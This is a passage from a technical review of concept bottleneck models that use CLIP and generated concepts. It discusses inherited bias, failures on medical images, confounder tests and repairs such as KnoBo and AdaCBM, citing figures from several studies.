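Swapping one pretrained model for another would show which biases pass into the concepts. Ramos and colleagues did this with models that caption images and answer questions about them, not with concept bottleneck models. They started with 29 versions of CLIP and picked ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model through a small trainable network and kept the training data and settings the same, so only the version of CLIP varied.

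The study then compared the bias of each CLIP model with the bias of the finished model, using several measures of gender, skin-tone and ethnic bias. None of the 28 comparisons showed a statistically significant relationship. The strongest had a rank correlation of 0.61 (p = 0.06). With only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

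Ramos and colleagues suggest that training made the models more alike. The average similarity between the different versions' image representations rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it. All the versions had to adapt to the same frozen language model, which may have removed most of the differences in bias.

This explanation gives little reassurance about CBMs, because neither LaBo nor Label-free CBM has a common target that would reduce the differences between versions of CLIP. LaBo leaves CLIP's vectors unchanged, and Label-free CBM trains towards CLIP's own scores. Ramos and colleagues also cite evidence that CLIP's biases affect tasks that use it without further training, which is closer to how LaBo works. Someone could repeat their experiment with ten versions of CLIP as scorers for the same CBM, but none of these studies did so.

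Tong and colleagues measured gender bias in a finished CBM. Their measure, bias amplification, compares how well a person's gender can be guessed from the model's predicted activity and from the true activity. The true activity already gives some information about gender, since on average 61.5 percent of the people in an activity have the same gender. Before comparing, they add random errors to the true labels until the labels are as inaccurate as the model's predictions. Any remaining difference means that the model's mistakes correlate with gender.

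| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, matching images with activity names | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| CBM with CLIP's scores | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features | 44.10% | 8.68% |

CLIP on its own wasn't trained on ImSitu, so its 7.12 percent can't come from ImSitu's labels. The CBM's figure is about a point higher, and that increase appeared when it was trained on the task. This fits the idea that the CBM inherits most of its gender bias from CLIP and learns a little more from the data. But the evidence is again indirect. All three models use the same version of CLIP, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would change with a different scorer.

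The bottleneck removed very little of the bias, even though most concepts are ordinary objects and places. Tong and colleagues suspect that information about gender leaks through unrelated concepts. If so, reading the concept list would not be enough to find the bias.

A version of CLIP with low overall bias may still be highly biased on some kinds of images. Ramos and colleagues sorted photographs into groups such as sports, music and people with guitars, then measured each version's bias within each group. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias over the whole dataset had the highest on photographs of people with guitars. Bias within a group clearly tracked overall bias only for watermarked photographs. Anyone building a concept bottleneck model with CLIP therefore has to check CLIP's bias on images like those the model will classify.

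These biases matter most in medicine, where there is also the least evidence about them. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) audits four CLIP-type models with phrases such as "Photo of a dentist". Two were trained on OpenAI's data and two on an open collection, so the audit can test whether a stereotype is particular to one family of models. But it uses photographs of health workers, so it doesn't show whether a scorer is more likely to miss a bone spur in a woman's X-ray than in a man's. None of the studies discussed here traces an error of that kind into a CBM.

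## Why do generated concepts fail on medical images?

A CBM with generated concepts can fail on a medical image in three ways. For example, a photograph of a melanoma, a skin cancer, may show a blue-whitish veil. Dermatologists treat this hazy bluish-white area over the lesion as a warning sign. The concept list may not mention the veil. If it does, the scorer may still score photographs with a veil no higher than those without one. Even with a good list and correct scores, the concepts may not be enough to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole.

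Each failure needs a different repair. A better language model could improve the list of concepts, but it can't fix a scorer that doesn't recognise a veil. Most papers report only how often the diagnosis is right, which doesn't show which of the three failures occurred. The most useful experiments rule out one or two of them.

### Eight findings that nearly match the full network

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a Post-hoc CBM for skin lesions with eight concepts that dermatologists use, such as blue-whitish veils. The CBM learned these concepts from labelled images in Derm7pt, a skin dataset, so it needed neither a generated list nor CLIP. They used the CBM on a separate dataset, HAM10000, which has about 10,000 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin. Its backbone had already learned to separate malignant from benign lesions in HAM10000.

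The CBM reached an AUC of 0.947 for malignancy, against 0.963 for the original network. Its weights also made medical sense. Blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks counted towards "malignant", while regular streaks and typical pigment networks counted towards "benign".

A bottleneck can therefore work on medical images, but the result is weaker evidence that the eight scores measure the eight findings. The network had already learned to separate the two classes, so eight directions loosely related to malignancy could combine into much the same classifier even if they didn't match the findings they were named after. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't test eight random directions, and they didn't compare the scores with a dermatologist's labels for HAM10000.

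The CBM did less well on ISIC, another collection of skin lesions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the backbone trained on HAM10000 and used 2,000 ISIC images for training. The CBM reached 0.736, against 0.821 for a linear classifier on the same features. This gap of 0.085 is hard to reconcile with their statement that the CBM matches the original model on both datasets. Adding a residual, which bypasses the concepts, raised the figure to 0.801, so the features contained useful information that the eight concepts didn't capture.

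They also warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue whitish veils". They didn't test this on skin images. All their experiments with CLIP concepts used everyday photographs.

### A doctor's list against GPT-4's

*AdaCBM* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2024) identifies three difficulties with using CBMs without annotated concepts in medicine. CLIP learned from general images and texts, so it does poorly on medical tasks without further training. A CBM usually needs many concepts to be accurate, which makes it harder to interpret. Accurate medical concepts are also hard to generate and select, partly because non-technical users find the existing filters difficult to adapt.

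They tested models on three tasks: distinguishing the seven types of skin lesion in HAM10000, four types of blood cell in microscope images, and five grades of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. All the models used the same CLIP image encoder.

| Task | Linear classifier on CLIP's features | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Blood cells | 74.5% | 63.7% |
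| Retinas | 78.0% | 75.7% |

Label-free CBM loses two or three points on images of skin and retinas but almost eleven on blood cells. LaBo's results are harder to interpret because, with the same number of concepts, the length of training changed its accuracy by about 12 points on blood cells and by up to 5 on skin lesions. Some of LaBo's apparent trouble with medical images therefore comes from slow training.

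In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced GPT-4's concepts with a senior doctor's, ten each for colour, shape, size and texture. With ten concepts per class, LaBo classified 73.7 percent of the skin lesions correctly using the doctor's concepts and 73.8 percent using GPT-4's.

This doesn't rule out problems with GPT-4's list. If CLIP can't recognise the findings, the two lists would do equally well even if one were much worse. The doctor also filled in the same four headings that the GPT-4 prompts used, so both lists would leave out anything that doesn't fit those headings, such as a lesion's location on the body.

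Some generated phrases are poor. The top concepts for one melanoma included "black is a common color seen in images", which describes a set of photographs rather than the lesion. None of these studies measured how many important findings the lists miss.

The explanations also suggest problems with the concept scores. For a healthy retina that LaBo and AdaCBM both classified correctly, the top concepts included both "no lesion visible" and "contain light pink microaneurysms". Microaneurysms are tiny bulges in the blood vessels and an early sign of the disease. Chowdhury and colleagues report classification accuracy but don't compare the concept scores with a doctor's labels, so their results don't show how common such contradictions are.

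### Diagnoses in place of findings

Debole and colleagues did compare concept scores with expert labels when they introduced VH-CBM, the method that spreads a few expert labels to similar images. Their skin dataset, Derma, has about 10,000 images, and the task is again to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Model | Concept AUC | Class F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBM with all expert labels | 0.91 | 0.68 |
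| LaBo | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images' worth of labels | 0.88 | 0.67 |

VLG-CBM's concept scores were no better than chance, although it had reached 0.91 on the bird photographs. The scores of LaBo and Label-free CBM were only slightly better than chance.

However, the "concepts" in this test are seven diagnoses rather than visual findings, and each image has exactly one of them. The diagnosis determines whether the lesion is malignant, so the concepts are sufficient for the task, which makes Derma a clean test of the scorer. But it tests whether the scorer can match a lesion with the name of a disease, and gives little evidence of whether it can recognise visual findings such as veils or streaks. A model could recognise a bluish-white haze, whose name describes its appearance, without recognising a dermatofibroma.

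VH-CBM uses CLIP's image vectors but not its text encoder, and with labels for less than 5 percent of the training images it came close to the fully annotated model. CLIP's image encoder evidently separates the seven diagnoses fairly well, and much of the failure must therefore lie in the link between the image vectors and the words. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) makes a related argument, also using skin diseases, about medical models that answer questions.

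*MM-Skin* (2025) tested whether vision-language models can diagnose skin lesions without task-specific training examples. LLaVA-1.6, a general model, was right on only 3.18 percent of the HAM10000 images. Picking one of the seven diagnoses at random would do better, so the model may have kept choosing a rare disease or given answers that didn't fit the options. Only one of the eight models tested passed 50 percent, and it had been trained on a large set of skin images and texts. Because the test measures diagnosis, a model could fail it even while recognising every finding.

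### Scoring findings by name

The most direct test of the scorer is in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (Nie, He and colleagues, 2025). It used five medical datasets with labels for individual findings. Several CLIP-type models judged each finding from its name by comparing the image with alternative phrases and choosing the most similar. The findings came from the datasets' own labels, so a poor concept list can't explain the errors, and the test involves no diagnosis.

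The table gives the AUC for two general models, CLIP and SigLIP, and for PMC-CLIP, a medical one.

| Images | CLIP | SigLIP | PMC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (Derm7pt) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Skin (SkinCon) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Blood cells | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Lung CT | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

CLIP is close to guessing on four of the five datasets. On breast ultrasound it is slightly worse than guessing, and the confidence interval (0.41 to 0.49) makes chance an unlikely explanation. CLIP scores 0.54 on Derm7pt, the dataset from which Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their eight concepts, including blue-whitish veils. This supports their warning, although the score is an average over several findings, not just the veil.

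SkinCon is the exception, perhaps because many of its findings have everyday names. Its list includes "scar", "purple", "yellow" and "black", which probably appeared often in the ordinary captions CLIP was trained on. Derm7pt's findings, such as an atypical pigment network, have names that are used almost only in dermatology.

Training on medical data helps less than one might expect. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on figures and captions from medical articles, scored 0.65 and 0.69 on the two skin datasets but only 0.52 on blood cells, below both general models. Nie and colleagues' model, ConceptCLIP, did best on average, with a reported gain of 10.9 percent over PMC-CLIP, which works out to an AUC of about 0.65. A doctor checking the explanations of such a model would still find many errors.

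The problem also occurs outside hospital scans and skin images. On microscope images of single blood cells, which have no surrounding anatomy to complicate recognition, none of these four models identified the cells' attributes much better than chance.

### Asking about one finding at a time

A model that answers questions might do better than one that only measures similarity. In *CBVLM*, Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such models, eight general and four medical, on images of skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinas. For each finding, they gave the model a short description written by ChatGPT and asked whether the finding was present or absent. A few skin findings had three options. A pigment network, for example, could be absent, typical or atypical.

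When the models had only the description, the general ones did better than the medical ones on all four datasets. The medical models may have scored lower because they failed to follow the instructions, not because they were worse at recognising findings. SkinGPT-4, a model for skin diseases, often described the image without choosing an option, and LLaVA-Med also had trouble giving valid answers.

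Patrício and colleagues then added up to four labelled images to each prompt, choosing the training images most similar to the one in question. This raised the performance of several models by more than 15 percent. The next table compares the best model on each dataset with a CBM trained on concept labels. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with a finding and the accuracy on images without it, so always answering "absent" gives 50 percent.

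| Images | Findings | Best model with examples | CBM trained on concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (Derm7pt) | 5 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Skin (SkinCon) | 22 | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 11 | 81.4% | 76.2% |
| Retinas | 4 | 82.7% | 59.1% |

These figures are far better than chance, but they don't show that the models can recognise the findings by themselves. Each prompt contained the correct answers for very similar images, so a model could score well by repeating them. The best model on Derm7pt was CheXagent, which specialises in chest X-rays. X-rays probably taught it little about pigment networks, so its score may come from copying the examples' answers. The table also shows the best of many combinations of model and prompt, so the figures are inflated if Patrício and colleagues chose those combinations by their test scores.

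A neural network, not a radiologist, labelled the findings in the X-ray dataset, so the 81.4 percent figure measures agreement between two models.

Even with four examples per prompt, the models had trouble detecting rare findings, which may be the ones that matter most for a patient. "Pleural other", a category for unusual changes in the lining of the lungs, occurred in only four X-rays, and none of the models detected it correctly. They also had trouble with lung lesions and atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

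All twelve models are openly available, and most have around 8 billion parameters. Patrício and colleagues leave testing larger and proprietary models to future work, so their results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 recognise individual findings.

### Why the words don't match the images

Scorers' trouble with medical findings is well documented, but its causes are less certain. One likely cause is that general training sets contain few medical images with informative text. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) attributes CLIP's weakness in medicine to the specialised vocabulary and to how medical images differ from everyday ones. It adds that models trained on medical images and texts still do worse than models built for a single task.

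Nie and colleagues gave CLIP and BiomedCLIP images from medical articles and had each model pick the matching caption for each image out of thousands. CLIP ranked the right caption first for 5.6 percent of the images and BiomedCLIP for 73.4 percent. BiomedCLIP may have trained on some of the same articles, which would exaggerate its lead.

Yet this large advantage in matching captions barely carries over to recognizing findings, where BiomedCLIP's average AUC is about 0.59, compared with CLIP's 0.54. The wording of captions and reports may explain why. An invented caption such as "Dermoscopic image of a melanoma on the back of a 54-year-old man" gives the type of image, the diagnosis and the location, but not what the lesion looks like. A model can learn to match this caption without connecting the word "veil" with a bluish-white haze. Doctors write for readers who already know what a melanoma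 looks like, so such captions are probably common, though none of these studies counted them.

*Derm1M* (2025) gives some evidence that better text helps. It trained a model, DermLIP, on a very large set of skin images with detailed descriptions. DermLIP classified skin diseases better than MONET, an earlier dermatology model with a larger image encoder. *Derm1M* attributes this to specialised training for both images and text, and to a text encoder that accepts longer descriptions. The comparison concerns diseases, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions helped with individual findings.

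Generated concepts probably also fail because many medical features are small or finely textured. CLIP models typically shrink an image to a few hundred pixels across and summarise it in one vector. If a retinal photograph is shrunk from 2,240 pixels wide to 224, a microaneurysm 10 pixels wide becomes a single pixel. Fine detail also separates a typical pigment network, which has thin, even lines and holes of similar size, from an atypical one, which has uneven lines and holes. A model needs that detail to tell the two apart, whereas it can recognise a dog from a blurry outline.

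Nie and colleagues have some evidence for this. Their model, ConceptCLIP, can compare a finding with separate regions of an image as well as with the whole image, and it recognised findings consistently better when it used the regions. The researchers didn't sort the findings by size, so the test doesn't show whether the smallest ones gained the most.

Some findings also require measurement. In the descriptions that Patrício and colleagues used, a papule is a raised spot less than 1 centimetre across, and a plaque is a raised area more than 1 centimetre across. A close-up photograph without a ruler may not contain enough information for any model to tell them apart. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged on a chest X-ray by comparing its width with that of the chest. CLIP has no separate step for measuring or comparing, so it seems reasonable to expect more errors on such findings,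 but none of these studies tested them as a group.

### When correct findings are not enough

One could test whether the findings suffice for a diagnosis by giving a classifier the experts' labels for each image and comparing it with a network that uses the whole image. If the classifier did much worse, the findings would not be sufficient. Patrício and colleagues came close to this test with their CBMs trained on concept labels, but those CBMs diagnosed from predicted findings, which were often wrong.

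| Images | CBM trained on concept labels | Best standard network without concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Skin (Derm7pt) | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Skin (SkinCon) | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Retinas | 23.6% | 39.1% |

These are balanced accuracies for the diagnosis. On SkinCon, the CBM did no better than a model that gives every patient the same answer, although its balanced accuracy on the findings was 72.8 percent. Either the errors in the scores were enough to ruin the diagnosis, or the final layer failed to learn from the scores, or findings such as "papule" and "crust" provide too little information about cancer. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and neither can the results from the question-answering models, because those models get the image again along with the findings when they make the diagnosis.

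There is a medical reason to think the concepts for the retinas fall short. The task has five grades of severity, but the list has only four yes-or-no findings: microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates (deposits) and soft exudates (pale patches). Doctors also consider the number and spread of haemorrhages, which a yes-or-no finding doesn't record, and they recognise the most severe grade by the growth of new blood vessels, which the list omits.

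Even so, CLAT, a concept-based model for retinal diseases, reached 78.9 percent on the same retinas with the same four findings. It used a model trained on retinal images to represent the concepts. Its scores may have contained information about severity, since a graded score for "haemorrhages" can rise with their number even though the label is only yes or no. That would help the diagnosis, but a doctor who read the score as the chance that any haemorrhage is present would misunderstand it.

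Findings can be enough for an accurate diagnosis when they closely match the ones doctors use to make it. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays, where radiologists had labelled features that doctors also use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing.

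## What makes generated concepts work better in medicine?

Researchers have tried to repair each part of a medical CBM, from the concept list to the final layer. They usually judge a repair by how often the diagnosis is right, but a model can reach the right diagnosis from the wrong cues. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested models on images where those cues lead to wrong diagnoses. Their model, KnoBo, takes its concepts from medical texts and trains a detector for each one.

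### A shortcut that reverses

Suppose the healthy X-rays in a training set come mostly from young patients and the diseased ones mostly from old patients. A classifier can then do well by recognising age. Age is a confounder here, a factor that is correlated with the diagnosis in the data but isn't what the classifier should detect.

Yang and colleagues built ten datasets with a confounder. In the five chest X-ray datasets, it is the patient's sex, age, race or position during the scan, or the collection the image came from. In the five skin datasets, it is sex, age, the part of the body, skin colour or the hospital. Each dataset has two classes:

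1. In the training images, one class comes entirely from one group and the other class from the other group. For example, all the diseased patients are old and all the healthy ones are young.
2. The validation images, which researchers use to choose the best version of a model, have the same pairing.
3. The test images have the opposite pairing, so the diseased patients are young and the healthy ones are old.

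A classifier that has learned only to recognise age gets every test image wrong, whereas random guessing would get about half right because the two classes are equally common. Validation accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut also works on the validation images.

The table gives average accuracy on images with the training pairing, on images with the reversed pairing, and on ten datasets (five of each kind) without a deliberate confounder.

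| Model | X-rays: same, reversed, ordinary | Skin: same, reversed, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7%, 17.0%, 70.2% | 95.6%, 47.6%, 84.3% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 95.2%, 30.7%, 73.8% | 91.9%, 52.1%, 82.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a residual | 95.2%, 30.6%, 74.7% | 92.2%, 52.0%, 81.7% |
| LaBo | 93.5%, 34.8%, 72.1% | 89.9%, 51.4%, 80.0% |
| Network trained on KnoBo's concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9%, 55.1%, 67.0% | 88.9%, 59.1%, 77.2% |
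| KnoBo | 89.7%, 58.8%, 73.1% | 86.0%, 70.5%, 78.1% |

The accuracy of the vision transformer, an ordinary image network, fell from 96.7 to 17.0 percent on the X-rays. It did worst when the confounder was the collection the X-rays came from, falling from 99.9 to 0.1 percent, because it had learned to tell the two collections apart almost perfectly while learning almost nothing about the disease.

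KnoBo recovered 41.8 points on the X-rays and 22.9 on the skin lesions. (Its five skin results average 71.9 percent, slightly more than the published summary in the table.) But its 58.8 percent on the X-rays is only nine points better than guessing. On the reversed X-rays, it scored 38.8 percent when the confounder was age and 45.3 percent when it was the patient's position. Both are worse than guessing, so KnoBo must still have relied partly on the shortcut.

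On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo was 1.6 points less accurate than the best model. On ordinary skin images, it was 6.2 points less accurate than the vision transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of a large set of skin images with text for training the detectors.

Post-hoc CBM used the same concept list as KnoBo but did no better than a linear classifier without concepts. Its residual lets the confounder affect the diagnosis without passing through the concepts.

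The most informative comparison is the last one in the table, with a network trained on KnoBo's concept data but without a bottleneck. This network reached 55.1 percent on the reversed X-rays, so most of KnoBo's gain there could come from the extra medical training rather than the bottleneck. KnoBo was ahead of this network by 11 points on skin lesions and 6 points on ordinary X-rays.

Real confounders are rarely this extreme, but a weaker one can reduce accuracy nearly as much. In *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had built similar X-ray datasets a year earlier. When every normal training image came from a patient aged 16 or under and every abnormal one from a patient aged 70 or over, a linear classifier on a medical model's features got 9.4 percent of test images right with the pairing reversed. When they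 weakened the pairing to 90 percent, it got only 13.7 percent right.

### Concepts from medical texts

KnoBo builds one concept list for all chest X-rays and another for all skin lesions. By default, it uses 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, cut into 156.9 million short passages:

1. A search program finds passages that match the name of a disease, such as "atelectasis".
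2. GPT-4 receives these passages and writes concepts in the form of yes-or-no questions. A passage about diagnosing atelectasis led to "Is there lung collapse?"
3. Each new concept becomes a search query, and the process repeats until the list has 150 concepts.

Every question links to the passage it came from, so a doctor can check the source. The list of questions also doesn't depend on the training images for a particular task. LaBo uses those images to select its phrases, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a confounder can influence the selection.

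They also built lists from medical textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls (an online medical reference), and had GPT-4 write one without any texts. The overall score in the next table gives equal weight to the confounded and the ordinary datasets.

| Source of the concepts | X-rays | Skin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without texts | 72.9% | 77.7% |
| Textbooks | 72.4% | 77.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.8% | 77.8% |
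| StatPearls | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| PubMed | 73.7% | 78.2% |

PubMed was the best source overall, but it beat GPT-4 alone by less than a point. On X-rays, the other three sources did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. This is probably because GPT-4 had already learned much of this material in training. The stronger argument for using texts is that people can trace each concept to its source.

Two medical students rated 30 concepts from each list on a scale from 1 to 4. For relevance to diagnosis, the PubMed concepts averaged 3.70 on X-rays and 3.83 on skin images, slightly below the 3.83 and 3.93 for GPT-4 alone. The students gave lower ratings for whether a concept could be verified from the image, where the PubMed concepts averaged 2.77 on X-rays and 3.20 on skin images. A medical text can mention a symptom or test result that no X-ray shows, and the search doesn't remove it. The students rated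 only the questions themselves and did not check whether KnoBo answered them correctly for particular images.

### Asking GPT-4 directly

Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4 which visual attributes help to recognise a disease in a chest X-ray, without using the texts. They also used it to shorten the answers, remove repetition and pick the most distinctive concepts. The final lists are short, with 28 concepts for one large X-ray dataset and 12 for another. For fluid in the lungs, they include "Kerley B lines", thin horizontal lines near the edge of the lung.

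They then compared several concept lists using the same scorer. The age test below has the full reversal, and the ordinary test uses randomly split X-rays from the same hospital.

| Concept list | Age test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT | 44.9% | 63.2% |
| Radiologists' descriptions | 44.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4's concepts plus their negations | 41.3% | 62.9% |
| Concepts GPT-4 extracted from 100 X-ray reports | 38.5% | 62.7% |

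All five lists scored within 0.6 points of each other on the ordinary test, but the best list was 12 points ahead of the worst on the age test. A comparison on ordinary data can therefore miss differences that matter when the patient population changes.

The radiologists' list was randomly selected from a larger set of descriptions to match the length of GPT-4's list, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 knows more about X-rays than radiologists do. A board-certified radiologist preferred GPT-4's concepts for their style and broad coverage, but this was also a judgement of the list, whereas the accuracies in the table are for the diagnosis.

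### Selecting phrases with a statistical test

Chowdhury and colleagues put more effort into choosing among GPT-4's phrases in AdaCBM, which they tested on skin lesions, blood cells and retinas. Their prompts cover a disease's colour, shape, size and texture, and set the phrase length, from three or four words up to ten. These instructions replace the filters and the shortening step that other methods apply afterwards.

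To choose phrases for a class, AdaCBM compares CLIP's scores on images of that class with its scores on all other images. It uses the statistic from Welch's t-test:

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

Here μ₁ is the average score in the class, σ₁² is the variance of the scores and N₁ is the number of images. The symbols with subscript 2 are the same quantities for the other images. Suppose there are 100 images of melanoma and 400 others, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A phrase that averages 0.30 on melanomas and 0.25 on the rest has a t of about 8.9. A phrase that averages 0.26 on melanomas and 0.25 on the rest has a t of about 1.8, so AdaCBM ranks it lower.

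It also leaves out any phrase whose scores correlate above 0.9 with those of a phrase already chosen. This catches duplicates that a comparison of words would miss, since phrases with different wording can score highly on the same images.

The t-statistic measures how well a phrase separates the classes, so a phrase can score highly without describing them. If all the melanomas in a dataset came from one hospital whose photographs were darker, a phrase about dark colours could get a high t for that reason alone. Chowdhury and colleagues report that other selection methods worked about as well in AdaCBM, so the choice of phrases can't account for much of its accuracy.

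The cut-offs don't transfer easily to new data either. When Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) compared AdaCBM with their own method in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, AdaCBM's selection procedure removed nearly all the concepts on the CUB bird dataset until they loosened the cut-off (*Supplementary Material*).

### Detectors trained on reports

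KnoBo's more important change is to the scorer. Instead of comparing an image with a phrase, it trains a separate detector for each question, using images that already have a written description:

1. A language model, Flan-T5, receives the radiologist's report for an X-ray and a question such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" It decides whether the report implies that the answer is yes.
2. The answers become labels for the images.
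3. For each question, a logistic regression learns to predict the label from the image's features.

If x is the feature vector and w_c holds the weights for concept c, the detector's score is

g_c(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x · w_c))

The score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the concept is present. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, which contains 377,110 images with reports. Radiologists wrote these reports for patient care, so KnoBo can use them without paying anyone to label concepts.

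Yang and colleagues tested how much the detectors matter by replacing them with CLIP similarities. The overall score fell from 73.7 to 69.9 percent on X-rays and from 78.2 to 73.4 percent on skin lesions. Changing the text source changed the score by at most 1.3 points, so repairing the scorer clearly contributes more than repairing the text source.

The labels are still imperfect. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may not mention an old rib fracture, and the detector could then learn from a wrong "absent" label. There was no large collection of reports for skin lesions, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote captions for 56,590 photographs. The skin detectors therefore learn from GPT-4V's captions, including their mistakes.

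KnoBo's main experiments evaluated only the diagnosis and the concept list. If the detector for "waxy appearance" responds to something else that helps with diagnosis, those experiments wouldn't reveal it. A doctor would need to label some test images to find out. KnoBo also can't easily cover rare diseases, which have few images with text.

### Medical models as scorers

A simpler repair is to keep the usual procedure and replace CLIP with a model trained on medical images and texts. Yan and colleagues used BioViL, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. It produces a vector for each region of an image, not just one for the whole image. The concept score is the average similarity between the phrase and all H × W regions:

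s_i = (1 / HW) Σ_j Σ_k sim(v_jk, t_i)

Here v_jk is the vector for the region in row j and column k, and t_i is the vector for the phrase.

They also gave BioViL to Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM, so all the concept methods in their comparison had the same medical scorer:

| Model | Sex | Age | Age, 90% pairing | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on BioViL's features | 71.6% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 51.1% |
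| Post-hoc CBM | 77.4% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 51.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 78.9% | 32.9% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| Yan and colleagues' CBM | 79.6% | 50.7% | 53.4% | 62.4% |

In the last column, the task was to tell Covid-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. The non-Covid cases in the training set came from different medical systems than those in the test set. A medical scorer is not enough by itself, since Post-hoc CBM and Label-free CBM also used BioViL and still failed the age test. Yan and colleagues' version may lead because it has fewer trained parts through which information about age could reach the diagnosis. But its 50.7 percent would be no better than guessing if the two classes were equally common. It mostly avoided the shortcut without learning to recognise the disease reliably.

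KnoBo has since improved on this approach by training its detectors on reports. The two papers built their age datasets differently, so their results on those datasets can't be compared directly.

In dermatology, MONET, a vision-language model published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, can replace BioViL. So can DermLIP, the newer model from *Derm1M* that classified skin diseases more accurately.

### Turning similarities into labels

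De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a medical scorer to label concepts in a dataset that had none. The dataset contains real chest X-rays, each marked only for pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Their scorer was CXR-CLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on chest X-rays. The procedure resembles that of Label-free CBM, with different cut-offs:

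1. GPT-4o suggests concepts.
2. A filter drops phrases longer than 50 characters.
3. CXR-CLIP compares the phrases with each other and with the class names, and the filter drops any phrase with a similarity above 0.9.
4. The filter drops a phrase if its highest similarity with any training image is below 0.2.
5. For each remaining concept, a clustering method divides the similarities into a high group and a low group. Images in the high group get the label "present".

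The fourth step is lenient because it keeps a phrase if even one image reaches a similarity of 0.2, whereas Label-free CBM averages the similarity over five images.

The fifth step needs no fixed threshold between "present" and "absent", but it always creates two groups. For example, if four X-rays had similarities of 0.10, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.32, the method would label the last two "present", which seems reasonable. But if none of the X-rays showed the finding and the similarities were 0.10, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.20, it would still label the last two "present".

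An ordinary CBM trained on these labels detected pneumothorax with 76.6 percent accuracy, compared with 80.0 percent for a network without concepts. De Felice and colleagues' model, C²BM, reached 80.5 percent. It arranges the concepts in a graph of causes and effects, so that one concept can help predict another. But it also computes the weights in this graph from the image, so information from the image can also reach the diagnosis through those weights. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concept labels were good enough.

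The labels for the findings in these X-rays come from CXR-CLIP and were not made by hand. Any measure of concept accuracy on this dataset can therefore only show how well a model agrees with CXR-CLIP, and would count CXR-CLIP's mistakes as correct.

### Adapting CLIP to the task

AdaCBM keeps CLIP but adds a small trainable network, called an adapter, between the image encoder and the concepts. If x is the image vector and t_j is the vector for concept j, the score changes from x · t_j to

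F(x) · t_j

where F is the adapter. The phrases stay where they are, and training moves the image vectors towards or away from them. Each class can use only the phrases selected for it, so a phrase chosen for moles can't add to the total for melanoma.

The comparison below uses 10 concepts per class for AdaCBM and 50 for LaBo, which gave LaBo its best results.

| Task | Linear classifier on CLIP's features | LaBo | AdaCBM |
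|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 80.9% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Blood cells | 74.5% | 69.2% | 74.1% |
| Retinas | 78.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |

AdaCBM matches the linear classifier with far fewer concepts than LaBo. Using the senior doctor's concepts instead of GPT-4's changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so the gain seems to come from the adapter.

The concept scores call for caution because the adapter learns only from the diagnoses, and nothing in its training rewards a correct score. If moving all melanomas towards "irregularly shaped lesions" improves the diagnosis, the adapter can move even a regularly shaped melanoma that way. Chowdhury and colleagues report diagnostic accuracy, which would rise whether or not the concept scores were correct. They leave improving the concepts' clinical accuracy to future work.

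Harmanani and colleagues later tested AdaCBM on breast scans. On ultrasound, it had an AUC of 0.879 for cancer, compared with 0.600 for Label-free CBM and 0.935 for the best CLIP network without concepts. On mammograms, the AUCs were 0.756, 0.700 and 0.824, respectively. The adapter improved on Label-free CBM, but on these images it didn't close the gap to a network without concepts.

### Limiting what the final layer can learn

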